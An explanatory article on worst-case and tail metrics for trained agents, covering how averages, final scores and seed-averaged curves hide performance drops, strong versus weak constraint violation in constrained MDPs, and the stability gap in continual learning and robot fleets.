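# Worst-case and tail metrics for the safety of trained agents

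## What is measured when a trained agent is tested

Worst-case and tail metrics score a trained agent by its failures instead of its average performance, which is the usual measure. An agent is a program that observes a situation, acts, observes the result and acts again. It may steer a robot arm, play a game or write software. Developers train an agent by letting it try a task, scoring what happens, and adjusting its parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make good outcomes more likely. This training is called reinforcement learning when the agent learns from its own attempts and a reward marks the good ones.

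An average success rate doesn't show how failures are spread over time. Suppose one robot drops one glass in fifty, at random, all year, while another drops nothing for 51 weeks and everything for one. Both handle about 98% of their glasses safely, but the second robot's owner would want to know about the bad week in advance.

### A fleet that learns while it works

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one shared agent that controlled 16 two-armed robots and kept learning as they worked. The robots restocked grocery shelves, brewed tea, made juice, mixed cocktails and packed shoes. The agent had first been trained on stored recordings. Each robot then sent its new attempts, good and bad, to a central computer, which mixed them with the old recordings and kept adjusting the agent's parameters. Every 50 training steps (a step is one adjustment), the computer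 sent the new parameters back to the robots. A human operator could take over when an attempt was going wrong. This online stage lasted four hours and yielded about 60 hours of robot experience.

A run is one complete training, from the starting parameters to the last adjustment. It involves many random choices, such as which recordings to draw next, and the seed is the number that fixes them. In a simulator, the same code with the same seed can in principle repeat a run exactly. The seed fixes less on physical robots, because an object such as a lemon rolls slightly differently each time.

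A checkpoint is the agent's parameters saved at one moment of training. Each set of parameters that the central computer sent to the robots was a checkpoint. A rollout, or episode, is one attempt at a task by a fixed agent, from start to end. Brewing one round of tea was a rollout, and typically took a robot three to five minutes.

Performance is whatever score the tester gives to rollouts. On the shelf task, Wang and colleagues recorded only success or failure. On the tea task, they scored each step 1, 0.5 or 0, giving 0.5 for a small imperfection or a single retry, and averaged the steps. A learning curve plots one run's performance against training time. Final performance is the score of the last checkpoint, or the average of the last few. Robotics papers usually speak of the "policy", the rule that turns observations into actions. For a single trained agent, "policy" and "agent" mean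 much the same thing.

The fleet's average over all eight tasks was 0.88 before the online stage and 0.95 after it. During that stage, the robots worked with whichever checkpoint they had last received, and the two averages don't measure how good those checkpoints were. Wang and colleagues also list as a limitation that their method does not explicitly model execution safety.

### Three directions of variation

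Let p(s, t) be the true performance of the checkpoint at training step t of a run with seed s, meaning the average score it would get over infinitely many rollouts. A tester can only estimate p(s, t) by averaging a finite number of rollouts, so the measured score depends on the training step, the seed, and chance variation in those rollouts. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) bases a set of reliability metrics on these three sources of variation.

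A tester can measure variation over time by keeping the seed fixed and following t. This shows whether the agent keeps what it has learned as training continues. Often it doesn't, partly because the agent's behaviour produces the data for its next adjustment, which then changes the behaviour that produces later data. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) describe agents that repeatedly improve, deteriorate and recover within a single run on a single task. They scored the successive policies of each run from the same 500 starting states to limit the effect of luck in individual rollouts, and used 30 seeds for each of seven simulated control tasks. Most developers have no measurements this precise, and some widely used software returns the last policy of the run whether or not it was a good one.

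If an agent is trained entirely in a simulator, a drop in performance during training wastes some computing time but harms nobody, unless the developer releases a checkpoint saved when performance was lowest. When an agent learns while in use, a drop affects everyone relying on it at that moment, and a fleet that shares one agent can fail all at once.

Companies already use this kind of learning outside the laboratory. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) describes a pilot on an active production line with the electronics maker Longcheer Technology. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding agent that learns from the people who use it, with a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

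Further learning can also make an agent worse. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on fleets of up to 96 robots that pool their experience to improve one policy. With 96 robots, success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. With eight, the policy ended below its starting level on both that task and assembling a stool. Robots in a fleet may also run different versions of the policy at the same time, so a bad checkpoint may affect only some of them.

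Comparing agents from the same training step, such as the last, across different seeds shows whether someone who repeated the training by the same recipe would get an equally good agent. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports training runs for agents that learn to reach whatever goal they receive. The runs shared the environment, network design, update rule and way of choosing goals, but success in testing ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67. Success during training was a poor guide to success in testing. One run with a training success of 0.46 reached 0.53 when tested, while another with 0.39 reached 0.67.

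In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) taught a low-cost robot arm to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket. One of the four policies was SmolVLA, a compact model that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of robot data. Cowling trained it further on 50 demonstrations in four separate runs, each with a different random seed. The resulting models succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten attempts. The seed affected only the order of the data and some random noise, because every run started from the same pretrained parameters.

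The models differed mainly in whether the arm started moving. The human demonstrations began with a pause, typically of 2.8 seconds, and some seeds apparently produced a model that had learned to stay still. When trained on 200 demonstrations, the four models never moved the arm in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of ten attempts each.

A developer who trains four models from different seeds and tests them all can discard the worst. If the developer trains only one, every user bears the risk of a bad seed, and the developer can't tell from that run alone whether the seed was a lucky one. In Cowling's experiment, such a developer could have reported either 90% or 30% in good faith for the same training recipe, depending on the seed.

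The remaining variation is between rollouts of one fixed agent, with the same seed and checkpoint. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) recommends freezing the policy, switching off deliberate exploration unless that is being tested, and running several episodes for every seed. Such a test estimates how often this agent will fail when somebody uses it. On two robots that had contributed no training data, the phone-packing policy failed in 25 of 120 trials before the 96-robot training and 2 of 120 after it. At the later rate, a line packing 1,000 phones a day would spoil about 17 boxes a day. Each of these failures affects one customer at a time, whereas a drop in a shared checkpoint's performance might spoil as many boxes over a year but all in one morning.

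### Telling the directions apart

A test score combines several sources of variation, and it is easy to attribute a result to the wrong one. Cowling measured how much chance in the rollouts can change a score by testing the same checkpoint twice on the same ten ball placements, for twelve pairs of tests. The two success counts in a pair differed by 2 on average. Of the 120 placements, 40 changed outcome between the two tests. About 44 would have changed if every attempt had been an independent draw at the pair's average success rate, so a result on any one placement was only weakly repeatable.

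If each point on a learning curve rests on ten rollouts, a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 may not reflect any change in the agent. Cowling estimates that two sets of ten attempts must differ by about six successes before chance is no longer a good explanation.

Differences between seeds can also arise by chance. The four SmolVLA models succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times in 10 trials each. If they all had the same true success rate, the best estimate of it would be 21 in 40, or 52.5%, and the expected variance of the counts would be 10 × 0.525 × 0.475, about 2.5. The actual variance is 8.25. By Cowling's exact test, equal models would differ this much about 2% of the time. Cowling made twenty such comparisons, though, so one result this unlikely would not be very surprising even if the models were equal. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the counts of arms that never started at 200 demonstrations,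 because equal models would differ that much only about one time in a thousand. For ACT, a policy that Cowling trained from scratch, the seeds mostly differed no more than repeated tests of a single model would.

A small spread between rollouts does not guarantee a small spread between training seeds. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports the spread of repeated tests of language models at fixed checkpoints. One checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 0.295 with a standard deviation of 0.009, and one of a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.662 with a standard deviation of 0.055. As the paper points out, each of these figures describes the evaluation of one finished checkpoint. They do not estimate how much a second training run would have differed, so anyone who read 0.009 as the uncertainty of the training method would be far too confident in the method.

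### Two invented learners

From here on, higher performance is better, and the tail of a performance distribution means its low end. Many fields measure losses instead, such as money lost or seconds of delay, so their worst outcomes are at the high end. Negating a loss turns it into a measure of performance.

The table shows two invented learners, each evaluated ten times in succession over a single run. Each number is one checkpoint's performance on a scale from 0 to 1. For simplicity, we treat the numbers as exact, as if each came from enough rollouts to make chance variation negligible.

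| Evaluation | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.857 | 0.857 |

Both columns add up to 8.57, so both learners average 0.857, and both end at 0.90. Learner B fell twice.

A tester can measure drops in an agent's performance by recording the lowest point, or how often performance falls below a stated limit and how long it stays there. Volatility measures how much performance varies from one evaluation to the next, and drawdown measures how far it has fallen below its previous best. Conditional value at risk averages a stated fraction of the outcomes, starting from the worst. For an agent that has stopped learning, a tester can check whether it succeeds in all of several attempts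 at the same task, or estimate the probability of a failure so rare that an ordinary test would probably not reveal it.

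## How averages and final scores hide failures

Learner B's two drops are obvious in a table of ten evaluations. But evaluations take time, so a developer might test only every third checkpoint. Evaluations 3, 6 and 9 give 0.84, 0.86 and 0.89 for learner A, and 0.93, 0.93 and 0.94 for learner B. Learner B now looks better at every test, with an average of 0.93 against 0.86, and steadier, because both of its drops happened between tests. A final score uses only one test per run, and it is 0.90 for both learners.

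The chance of catching a temporary drop in performance depends on how long it lasts and how often the developer tests. Suppose performance stays low for w training steps and the developer tests every m steps, where m is larger than w. If the drop starts at a random moment, the probability that a test falls inside it is w/m. Testing every 5,000 steps gives a 4% chance of catching a 200-step drop. Researchers tested far more often than usual and found the stability gap, a sharp, temporary loss of an old skill when training on a new task begins.

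Testing more often on a fixed budget leaves fewer rollouts for each test, which makes the curve noisier. Researchers often smooth the curve with a moving average, but this can hide a drop. A seven-point moving average of learner B's curve never falls below 0.83, although the curve itself falls to 0.55.

### Averages over seeds and tasks

Many papers train several seeds and plot only the mean curve. The lowest point of that curve is never below the average of the individual runs' lowest points. As before, let p(s, t) be the performance of seed s at step t. Since p(s, t) ≥ min_u p(s, u) for every s and t, averaging both sides over the seeds gives

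mean_s p(s, t) ≥ mean_s [min_u p(s, u)]

for every t, including the step at which the mean curve is lowest.

The lowest point on a mean learning curve can be far above the lowest scores of the individual seeds. Suppose ten seeds each stay at 0.90 except for one drop to 0.50, and each drops at a different step. The mean curve never falls below (9 × 0.90 + 0.50)/10 = 0.86, but the average of the ten minima is 0.50. Error bars barely help, because the standard error at each drop is 0.04 and the shaded band runs only from 0.82 to 0.90. Training more seeds makes the drops harder to see. With 100 seeds, the mean curve would dip only to 0.896.

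The two sides are equal if all the seeds reach their lowest point at the same step. A mean curve therefore shows a drop clearly when something in the training schedule causes it, such as a switch to a new task, but flattens drops that come at a different time in each run. Someone using all ten agents at once might care about the 0.86, since their combined output never falls below that level, but someone relying on just one will at some point have an agent that works half the time.

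Averages over tasks can also hide losses. The average score of Wang and colleagues' robot fleet rose from 0.88 to 0.95 over eight tasks. In an invented example, eight tasks that all started at 0.88 would give the same two averages if seven rose to 1.00 and the eighth fell to 0.60. The more tasks there are, the less losing one lowers the average. In a suite of 50 tasks, the average falls by only 0.018 if an agent completely forgets a task it used to do 90% of the time. Robot models do lose the ability to do some tasks when developers train them further, as the section on counting failures describes.

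### Violations that cancel out

In an average over time, an unusually safe episode can offset an unsafe one. This problem affected a family of theorems about safe learning. Their setting is the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent's task. At each step, the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a limit d on the expected total cost of an episode. The agent starts without knowing the probabilities and learns over T episodes.

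Let c_t be the expected cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode t. There are two ways to add up its violations:

- weak violation: the sum of (c_t − d) over all episodes
- strong violation: the sum of max(0, c_t − d) over all episodes

An episode with a cost below the limit reduces the weak sum and leaves the strong sum unchanged. If the limit is 10 and the policies' costs alternate between 14 and 6, after 100 episodes the weak sum is 0 and the strong sum is 200.

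Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, pointed out that a bound on the strong sum implies a bound on the weak one, but not the reverse. They proved strong bounds for algorithms that solve a large optimisation problem in every episode. They could prove only weak bounds for primal-dual algorithms, which require less computation and which many practical methods use.

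A primal-dual algorithm puts a price λ on cost and trains the policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost. After each episode it adjusts the price:

λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + η(c_t − d)),

where η is a small step size. An expensive policy pushes the price up, so the next policies become careful. Careful policies bring the price down again, until risk pays once more. The update also explains why the weak sum looks so good. It implies that c_t − d is at most (λ_{t+1} − λ_t)/η, and when these terms are added up over all episodes, everything cancels except the first and last prices. The weak violation is therefore at most (λ_{T+1} − λ_1)/η. As long as the price doesn't grow without limit, the average weak violation per episode shrinks to zero or below, however widely the policies swing.

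Regret, the reward an agent misses by not using the best safe policy from the start, can cancel in the same way. An unsafe policy can earn more than the best safe one, which makes its regret negative and offsets the regret of an overcautious policy. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) observe in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm can be unsafe in every second episode and still have zero weak regret, the measure that allows this cancellation.

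Müller and colleagues also showed that this happens in practice, at least on small problems. They ran the standard primal-dual algorithm on a randomly generated task with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and it kept swinging across the limit throughout the run. A larger learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller. They had deliberately made the reward and constraint conflict, because otherwise the constraint is easy to satisfy and nothing oscillates. Their own algorithm damps the swings with two extra terms, one that favours policies with some randomness and one that pulls the Lagrange multiplier towards zero. The standard algorithm did better than theirs on the weak sums but worse on the strong sums.

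Müller and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the damped algorithm's strong violation grows no faster than T^0.93. Any such bound also limits the number of unsafe episodes. Each episode that exceeds the limit by at least ε adds at least ε to the strong violation, so there can be at most (strong violation)/ε of them. In the alternating example above, 200/4 gives exactly the 50 bad episodes. Since T^0.93 grows more slowly than T, the share of episodes that are unsafe by ε or more must approach zero as T grows, though this may happen slowly. With ten times as many episodes, the guaranteed average violation falls by only 15%. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee that every episode will be safe, because an agent that knows nothing about an action has to try it to find out that it is unsafe.

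*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) has since tightened the bound to order √T with an efficient primal-dual method. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had already reached that order, but its algorithm needs more computation. At that rate, running ten times as many episodes lowers the guaranteed limit on the average violation by 68%.

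Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, made the agent aim for a stricter limit than the real one, with a safety margin that shrinks as it learns. The total strong violation then stays nearly constant however long training lasts. The tradeoff is a bound on reward regret of order T^(5/6), which is worse than the √T of Stradi and colleagues. Zuo and colleagues also had to multiply the margin by 0.00001 in their experiments because the theoretical margin was too cautious to be practical, so the proof doesn't directly cover the version they tested.

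A developer usually releases a single policy, and a guarantee about the average of all the policies during training doesn't ensure that this one is safe. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, prove guarantees for the final policy and extend them to problems with too many states to list in a table. For small problems, they also reduce the number of episodes required. Halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes under their bound, compared with about 16,000 times as many under the earlier analysis.

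Even the strong sum contains an average, because the cost c_t is a policy's expected cost over all the rollouts it might produce. A policy with a cost of 0 in 99% of rollouts and 900 in the other 1% has an expected cost of 9. This is below the limit of 10, so the policy adds nothing to the strong violation.

### Choosing a checkpoint and dropping a run

Researchers also decide which checkpoints and runs go into the average. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a world model, a network that predicts what will follow each action, on 872 recordings of people landing a simulated spacecraft. To land the craft, a planner tried sequences of actions inside the model, carried out the first action of the best sequence, and planned again. A landing that scores above +200 counts as perfect, and one below −100 as catastrophic.

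They saved 100 checkpoints over the run and tested each on 20 landings. In the run they studied most closely, the smoothed score peaked at +153 about three-fifths of the way through training and later collapsed. But the validation loss, the average prediction error on recordings not used in training, kept improving. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have chosen one from after the collapse.

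Five of eight seeds collapsed with the same code and data. One seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. Smolyanskiy and Shock looked for a warning sign that needs no test landings. They screened 108 summaries of the model's behaviour, and none passed a statistical test that corrected for the number of candidates. The best one had a correlation of 0.82 with the outcome across the screened runs, but almost no correlation across twelve new runs. In earlier versions of the paper, they had claimed that a measure of their own could select good checkpoints, based on a correlation of −0.71 in a single run. They withdrew that claim after other runs gave correlations ranging up to +0.79.

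Part of the problem may be that the loss averages over every recorded step, about 200 per landing, and a crash is only one of them. When predicting 25 steps ahead, the model scored a crash at about −7 to −10 instead of the true −100. It made the same error in healthy runs, so the error can't explain which runs collapse.

A language model can also improve on an average score while getting worse in other ways. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, repeatedly trained the small language model GPT-2 on its own generated text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, improved from 30.9 to 23.0 over the first two rounds, but the variety of its predictions was already shrinking. By the tenth round its perplexity had risen to 208.

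If test landings are the only reliable guide, testing every checkpoint and keeping the one with the highest score avoids the collapse. But that score tends to be too high, because a checkpoint can win partly by being lucky in the test. Among twenty equally good checkpoints with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score is on average 1.87 standard errors too high.

Smolyanskiy and Shock trained policies entirely inside a world model. The best of twenty saved policies averaged +217 over 100 landings and +190 over 100 new ones. Its catastrophic landings rose from two to five, which could be chance, and its worst score fell from −179 to −420.

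The policy with the best mean wasn't the safest either. Another policy, saved earlier in the same training, averaged +191 on the original 100 landings, with no catastrophes and a worst score of −40. The policy with the best mean averaged 26 points more, but its worst landing was much worse. The −40 is probably also optimistic, since it is the best of twenty worst scores on the same landings.

Leaving out entire runs can change a conclusion, even when researchers disclose it. *FlowEval* (Zhang, Yakunin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a quick measurement on a pretrained robot model can predict how much the model will gain from more training data. The researchers trained several models further on 17 simulated tasks, with 50, 150 or 500 demonstrations per task. Training one model, GR00T-N1.5, with 500 demonstrations was unstable, and 5 of the 17 runs collapsed. The researchers explained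 why they then excluded all 17 of these runs from their main analysis, including the 12 that had not collapsed.

Across only the runs with 50 and 150 demonstrations, the measurement was strongly related to the gain from extra data (p < 10⁻⁷). Another analysis in the paper, which apparently also included the 500-demonstration runs, found essentially no relationship for this model (p = 0.97). The figures for the other models are the same in both analyses.

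Excluding collapsed runs can be reasonable, because they show little about how much extra data helps when training works. But the finding then applies only to training that stays stable, and a developer who collects 500 demonstrations can't know beforehand whether theirs will. If 12 stable runs succeeded 80% of the time and 5 collapsed runs succeeded 10% of the time, the average success rate would be 80% without the collapsed runs and 59% with them.

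Zhang and colleagues also scored each run by its best checkpoint. A run that reached 80% and then collapsed would count as 80%, so adding the collapsed runs back in wouldn't fully show the collapses. They do report how many runs collapsed in each condition, which readers couldn't have known otherwise.

### When the mean is enough

The mean success rate fully describes an agent whose attempts each succeed or fail independently, with the same probability of success p. In that case, p determines the probability of any sequence of successes and failures. In n attempts, the agent fails n(1 − p) times on average and has a probability p^n of never failing. At p = 0.98, that means an average of two failures per hundred attempts and a 13% chance of none. This describes the robot that drops one glass in fifty at random, but not the robot that drops everything for a week, whose failures are clustered.

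Researchers can check the assumption by repeating tests. In Cowling's repeated tests of the robot arm, outcomes changed almost as often as independent draws would have. For those checkpoints, the success rate almost fully described success and failure on the test placements, but it left out the differences between training seeds.

The mean is also the right measure if only the total matters. If a delivery company pays for its robots' electricity by the month, one day's savings can offset another day's overspending, so the company should track the weak sum of (c_t − d). In automated anaesthesia, an example from Zuo and colleagues, a careful hour does not make up for an earlier overdose.

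A mean near the top of a bounded scale is enough to limit how many scores can be low. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.999, at most 1% of them can be 0.9 or lower, because each of those is at least 0.1 below 1 and the average is only 0.001 below 1. With an average of 0.857, which learners A and B share, almost a third of scores could be 0.55 or lower.

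## The lowest point: minimum accuracy after a skill is learned

The nadir is the lowest performance in a stated period. Over the ten evaluations of the two invented learners, the nadir is 0.80 for learner A and 0.55 for learner B. Learner B lost accuracy it once had, since it had scored 0.93 one evaluation earlier. Learner A's nadir is only its first score, and it would probably have been lower if the tester had begun earlier in training. A learner followed from its random initial parameters usually has a nadir close to zero, which shows only that it once had to learn the task.

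The period therefore has to start after the agent has acquired the skill, and the tester has to decide beforehand what counts as acquiring it. Suppose the skill counts as learned at the first score of 0.85 or more, and the nadir is the lowest score from then on. Learner A reaches 0.85 at evaluation 4 and has a nadir of 0.85. Learner B qualifies at once and has a nadir of 0.55. With a threshold of 0.90, learner A qualifies only at its last evaluation, so there are no later scores to take a minimum over.

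A run that never learns the skill has no lowest point, so the tester should also report how many runs never learned it. Otherwise, a training method that rarely teaches the skill could look very safe. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of whether memory helps agents in a simulated grid world, records whether each run learned the skill.

### Formulas for a sequence of tasks

In continual learning, a model trains on one task after another, and the end of training on a task is a natural point to start tracking drops in performance on it. *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) defines several worst-case metrics that are measured from that point. The paper uses image classifiers, whose accuracy is the share of test images they label correctly.

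Let a_i(n) be the accuracy on task i after training step n, and let T_i be the step at which training on task i ends. Suppose the model is now at step t and is learning task k. Its average minimum accuracy takes the lowest point of each earlier task and averages these over the tasks:

min-ACC = (1/(k − 1)) × Σ_{i<k} min_{T_i < n ≤ t} a_i(n)

Worst-case accuracy adds the present accuracy on the task that the model is learning:

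WC-ACC = (1/k) × a_k(t) + (1 − 1/k) × min-ACC

Suppose a model has learned three tasks. Its accuracy on the first fell as low as 0.50 but ended at 0.80, its accuracy on the second fell as low as 0.70 but ended at 0.90, and its accuracy on the third ended at 0.95. The average minimum accuracy over the first two tasks is 0.60, the worst-case accuracy is 0.95/3 + (2/3) × 0.60 = 0.72, and the final average accuracy over all three tasks is 0.88.

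At the end of a task, worst-case accuracy cannot exceed the final average accuracy. Both metrics use the same score for the newest task and give it the same weight. For each older task, worst-case accuracy uses the minimum of a set of measurements that includes the final accuracy, so the minimum cannot be higher than the final accuracy. This holds however often the tester measures accuracy, as long as the tester includes the last checkpoint and uses the same test images for both metrics.

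Windowed forgetting doesn't need a starting moment. It is the largest fall from an earlier accuracy to a later one within any w evaluations in a row, averaged over the tasks:

WF^w = average over tasks of max (a_i(m) − a_i(n)), where m comes before n and both lie within the same w evaluations

Learner A's accuracy never fell, so its windowed forgetting is 0 for any window. Learner B's windowed forgetting is 0.38, from the drop in accuracy between evaluations 3 and 4. If the window covers the whole run, windowed forgetting is the same as the largest drawdown.

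Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, divide the drop by the accuracy that the model started from. For one old task, while the model trains on a new one,

SG = (accuracy before the new task − lowest accuracy during it) / accuracy before the new task

A fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.45 scores 0.5, and so does a fall from 0.20 to 0.10. Dividing by the accuracy before the fall makes tasks of different difficulty comparable, although users lose far more correct answers in the first case. As Łapacz and colleagues point out, the measure also does not account for recovery. A model that falls to zero and then regains everything scores 1, the same as a model that stays at zero.

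### Testing at every step

Researchers in continual learning usually tested a model only when it had finished a task. De Lange and colleagues tested after every training step. On their Split-MiniImagenet benchmark, a model learned to recognise 100 kinds of object in 20 tasks of five kinds each. It used experience replay, keeping up to 10,000 old images and mixing some of them into each batch of new ones. After the last task, its average accuracy over all 20 tasks was 32.9%.

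The table shows how the worst-case metrics changed with the interval between tests, as averages over five seeds, in per cent.

| Steps between tests | Average minimum accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Windowed forgetting, 10 evaluations | Windowed forgetting, 100 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 60.9 | 63.0 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 57.7 | 59.3 |

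An average minimum of 0.5% is worse than random guessing among 100 kinds of object, which would be right 1% of the time. At its lowest point on an old task, the model assigned nearly all of that task's images to other tasks. The worst-case accuracy is higher only because it gives the newest task a weight of one twentieth, and the model must have scored a little over 70% on that task.

Each task took about 200 steps, so an evaluation interval of 1,000 steps spans about five tasks. The minimum at that interval was still 3.6%, far below the final average. This model forgot so much that almost any evaluation schedule would have shown the forgetting.

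Frequent testing made a bigger difference on Split-MNIST, where a model learns handwritten digits two at a time. The average minimum accuracy was 91.3% when De Lange and colleagues tested every 100 steps and 73.0% when they tested every step. The sparser tests mostly missed the stability gap, so a developer relying on them would have seen a fairly steady model.

Whether infrequent testing catches a drop in accuracy also depends on chance. On a third benchmark, Split-CIFAR10, accuracy on one task dropped to zero, and testing every 100 steps missed the drop completely in two of five seeds.

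As tests become less frequent, windowed forgetting over ten evaluations rises from 56.6 to 60.9 and then falls, because less frequent testing has two opposing effects. The window always contains ten evaluations, so it covers ten steps when accuracy is tested at every step and about 100 when it is tested at every tenth, which gives accuracy more time to fall. But less frequent tests also miss peaks and troughs, which makes the measured fall smaller.

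The table shows the effects of window length and test frequency separately. With a test at every step, widening the window from ten to 100 steps raises windowed forgetting from 56.6 to 64.6. If the window stays at about 100 steps but contains only ten tests, windowed forgetting falls to 60.9. Reports of windowed forgetting should therefore also give the window's length in training steps.

### Why the old skill drops first

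De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by splitting each update into two parts. Training lowers a loss, a measure of the model's errors, by moving the parameters against the loss's gradient, which is its slope in each direction. The total gradient is a weighted sum:

∇L = α ∇L_plasticity + (1 − α) ∇L_stability

The plasticity part of each update improves the new task, and the stability part protects the old ones. When a new task begins, the model has just finished learning the old ones, so their loss is near a minimum and its slope is close to zero. The first update therefore comes almost entirely from the plasticity part. It moves the parameters away from the old minimum, which raises the loss on the old tasks. The slope of that loss then grows, and the model relearns what it has just forgotten.

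We can see this in an invented model with two parameters, x and y. The old task's loss is x²/2 and the new task's loss is (x + y − 1)²/2. Training on the old task ended at x = 0, y = 0, and both losses are zero at x = 0, y = 1. If we minimise the sum of the two losses with a step size of 0.5, x takes the values 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16 on its way back to 0, while y climbs towards 1. The old task's loss jumps from 0 to 0.125 at the first step and then falls back towards 0. Smaller steps reduce this jump but don't remove it, since x still rises to about 0.27 before it returns, even with extremely small steps.

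The same explanation covers methods that penalise a model for moving away from its old parameters or outputs. When a new task begins, the model hasn't moved yet, so the penalty's gradient is zero and doesn't stop the first update from lowering accuracy on old tasks. The explanation fits gradient episodic memory less well, because that method alters any update that would raise the loss on stored old examples. De Lange and colleagues expected it might avoid the gap, but on Split-MNIST its gap was larger than ordinary replay's.

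The gap between final and minimum accuracy grows when tasks are less alike. In another experiment by De Lange and colleagues, a model learned the same digits in three rotations, each turned further than the last by a fixed angle. When the researchers increased this angle from 10 to 80 degrees, the final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while the average minimum accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%. A developer looking only at final accuracy would have thought the harder sequence was slightly worse.

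Better memory of old data may not close the gap. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained a classifier on all the data from every task so far, and its accuracy on the first task still dropped severely whenever a new task arrived. Our two-parameter model behaves the same way, although it trains on the exact loss for both tasks.

Hess and colleagues argue that the problem is the route training takes. In the invented model, moving y from 0 to 1 with x fixed at 0 would keep performance on the old task perfect throughout, but gradient descent leaves that path because it follows the steepest slope. They cite evidence that real networks also have low-loss paths between the old solution and the joint one, but finding such a path during training is harder. In preregistered experiments, they combined replay with gradient episodic memory's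 rule for altering updates and saw no clear and consistent benefit.

### The gap in agents that learn from their own attempts

A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data, unlike a classifier trained on a fixed set of labelled images. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) looked for the gap in agents that balance a pole on a cart. Each agent learned three tasks that had the same physics and rewards but differed in what the agent observed. A random rotation mixed the four numbers that describe the cart and pole, and a label told the agent which task it faced.

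They tested four standard algorithms. DQN and a version of SAC chose among separate actions, while DDPG and SAC chose a force on a continuous scale. They tuned the learning rates on ten seeds and then ran 50 new ones. Each agent kept practising all earlier tasks in equal shares after a new one began, so it had plenty of old experience. They tested the agent every 15 actions for the first 30,000 actions of each task and every 250 after that, averaging each test over 15 episodes.

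All four algorithms showed a sharp drop on an earlier task after at least one switch, followed by partial or complete recovery. The drop remained when the researchers kept the stores of past experience and the optimiser's internal state at each switch. In the original set-up, which was a possible cause of the drop, they had emptied the stores at every switch and refilled them with 1,000 actions' worth of experience from each task. The drop also remained when they reset the agents' exploration settings, and when they replaced the mean over seeds with a mean that leaves out the extremes.

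Pusch and colleagues also checked whether the drop could have been avoided. They tested agents along a straight line between the parameters at the end of one task and those at the end of the next. For both versions of SAC, performance on the first task stayed close to its level at the end points, so the drop during training was avoidable in principle. For DQN and DDPG, performance also dropped markedly along the straight line.

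The curves are averages over 50 seeds, so the lowest points of single runs are probably deeper. The experiment is also little evidence of how large the gap would be in a robot that switches from working on shelves to making tea, because balancing a pole on a cart is a very small problem and only the observations changed. It does show that the gap is not limited to image classification.

Language models have a similar problem. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) reports that when developers trained general models further on medical text, performance on medical questions, which the training was meant to improve, first fell and then rose.

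### Shrinking the gap

In the brain, noradrenaline temporarily makes neurons respond more strongly when something unexpected happens. In *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025) imitate this by multiplying the incoming weights of artificial neurons by a gain. The gain rises when the model's outputs are uncertain, as they are when the task switches, and then decays. A high gain makes the model learn in larger steps and, the researchers argue, makes the old task's loss less sensitive to those steps.

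On Split-MNIST, their method and gradient descent with momentum, the common optimiser they compared it with, both averaged 99.0% accuracy at the ends of the tasks. The average minimum accuracy was 97.6% with the gain and 72.5% without it, a 25-point difference that isn't visible in the final scores.

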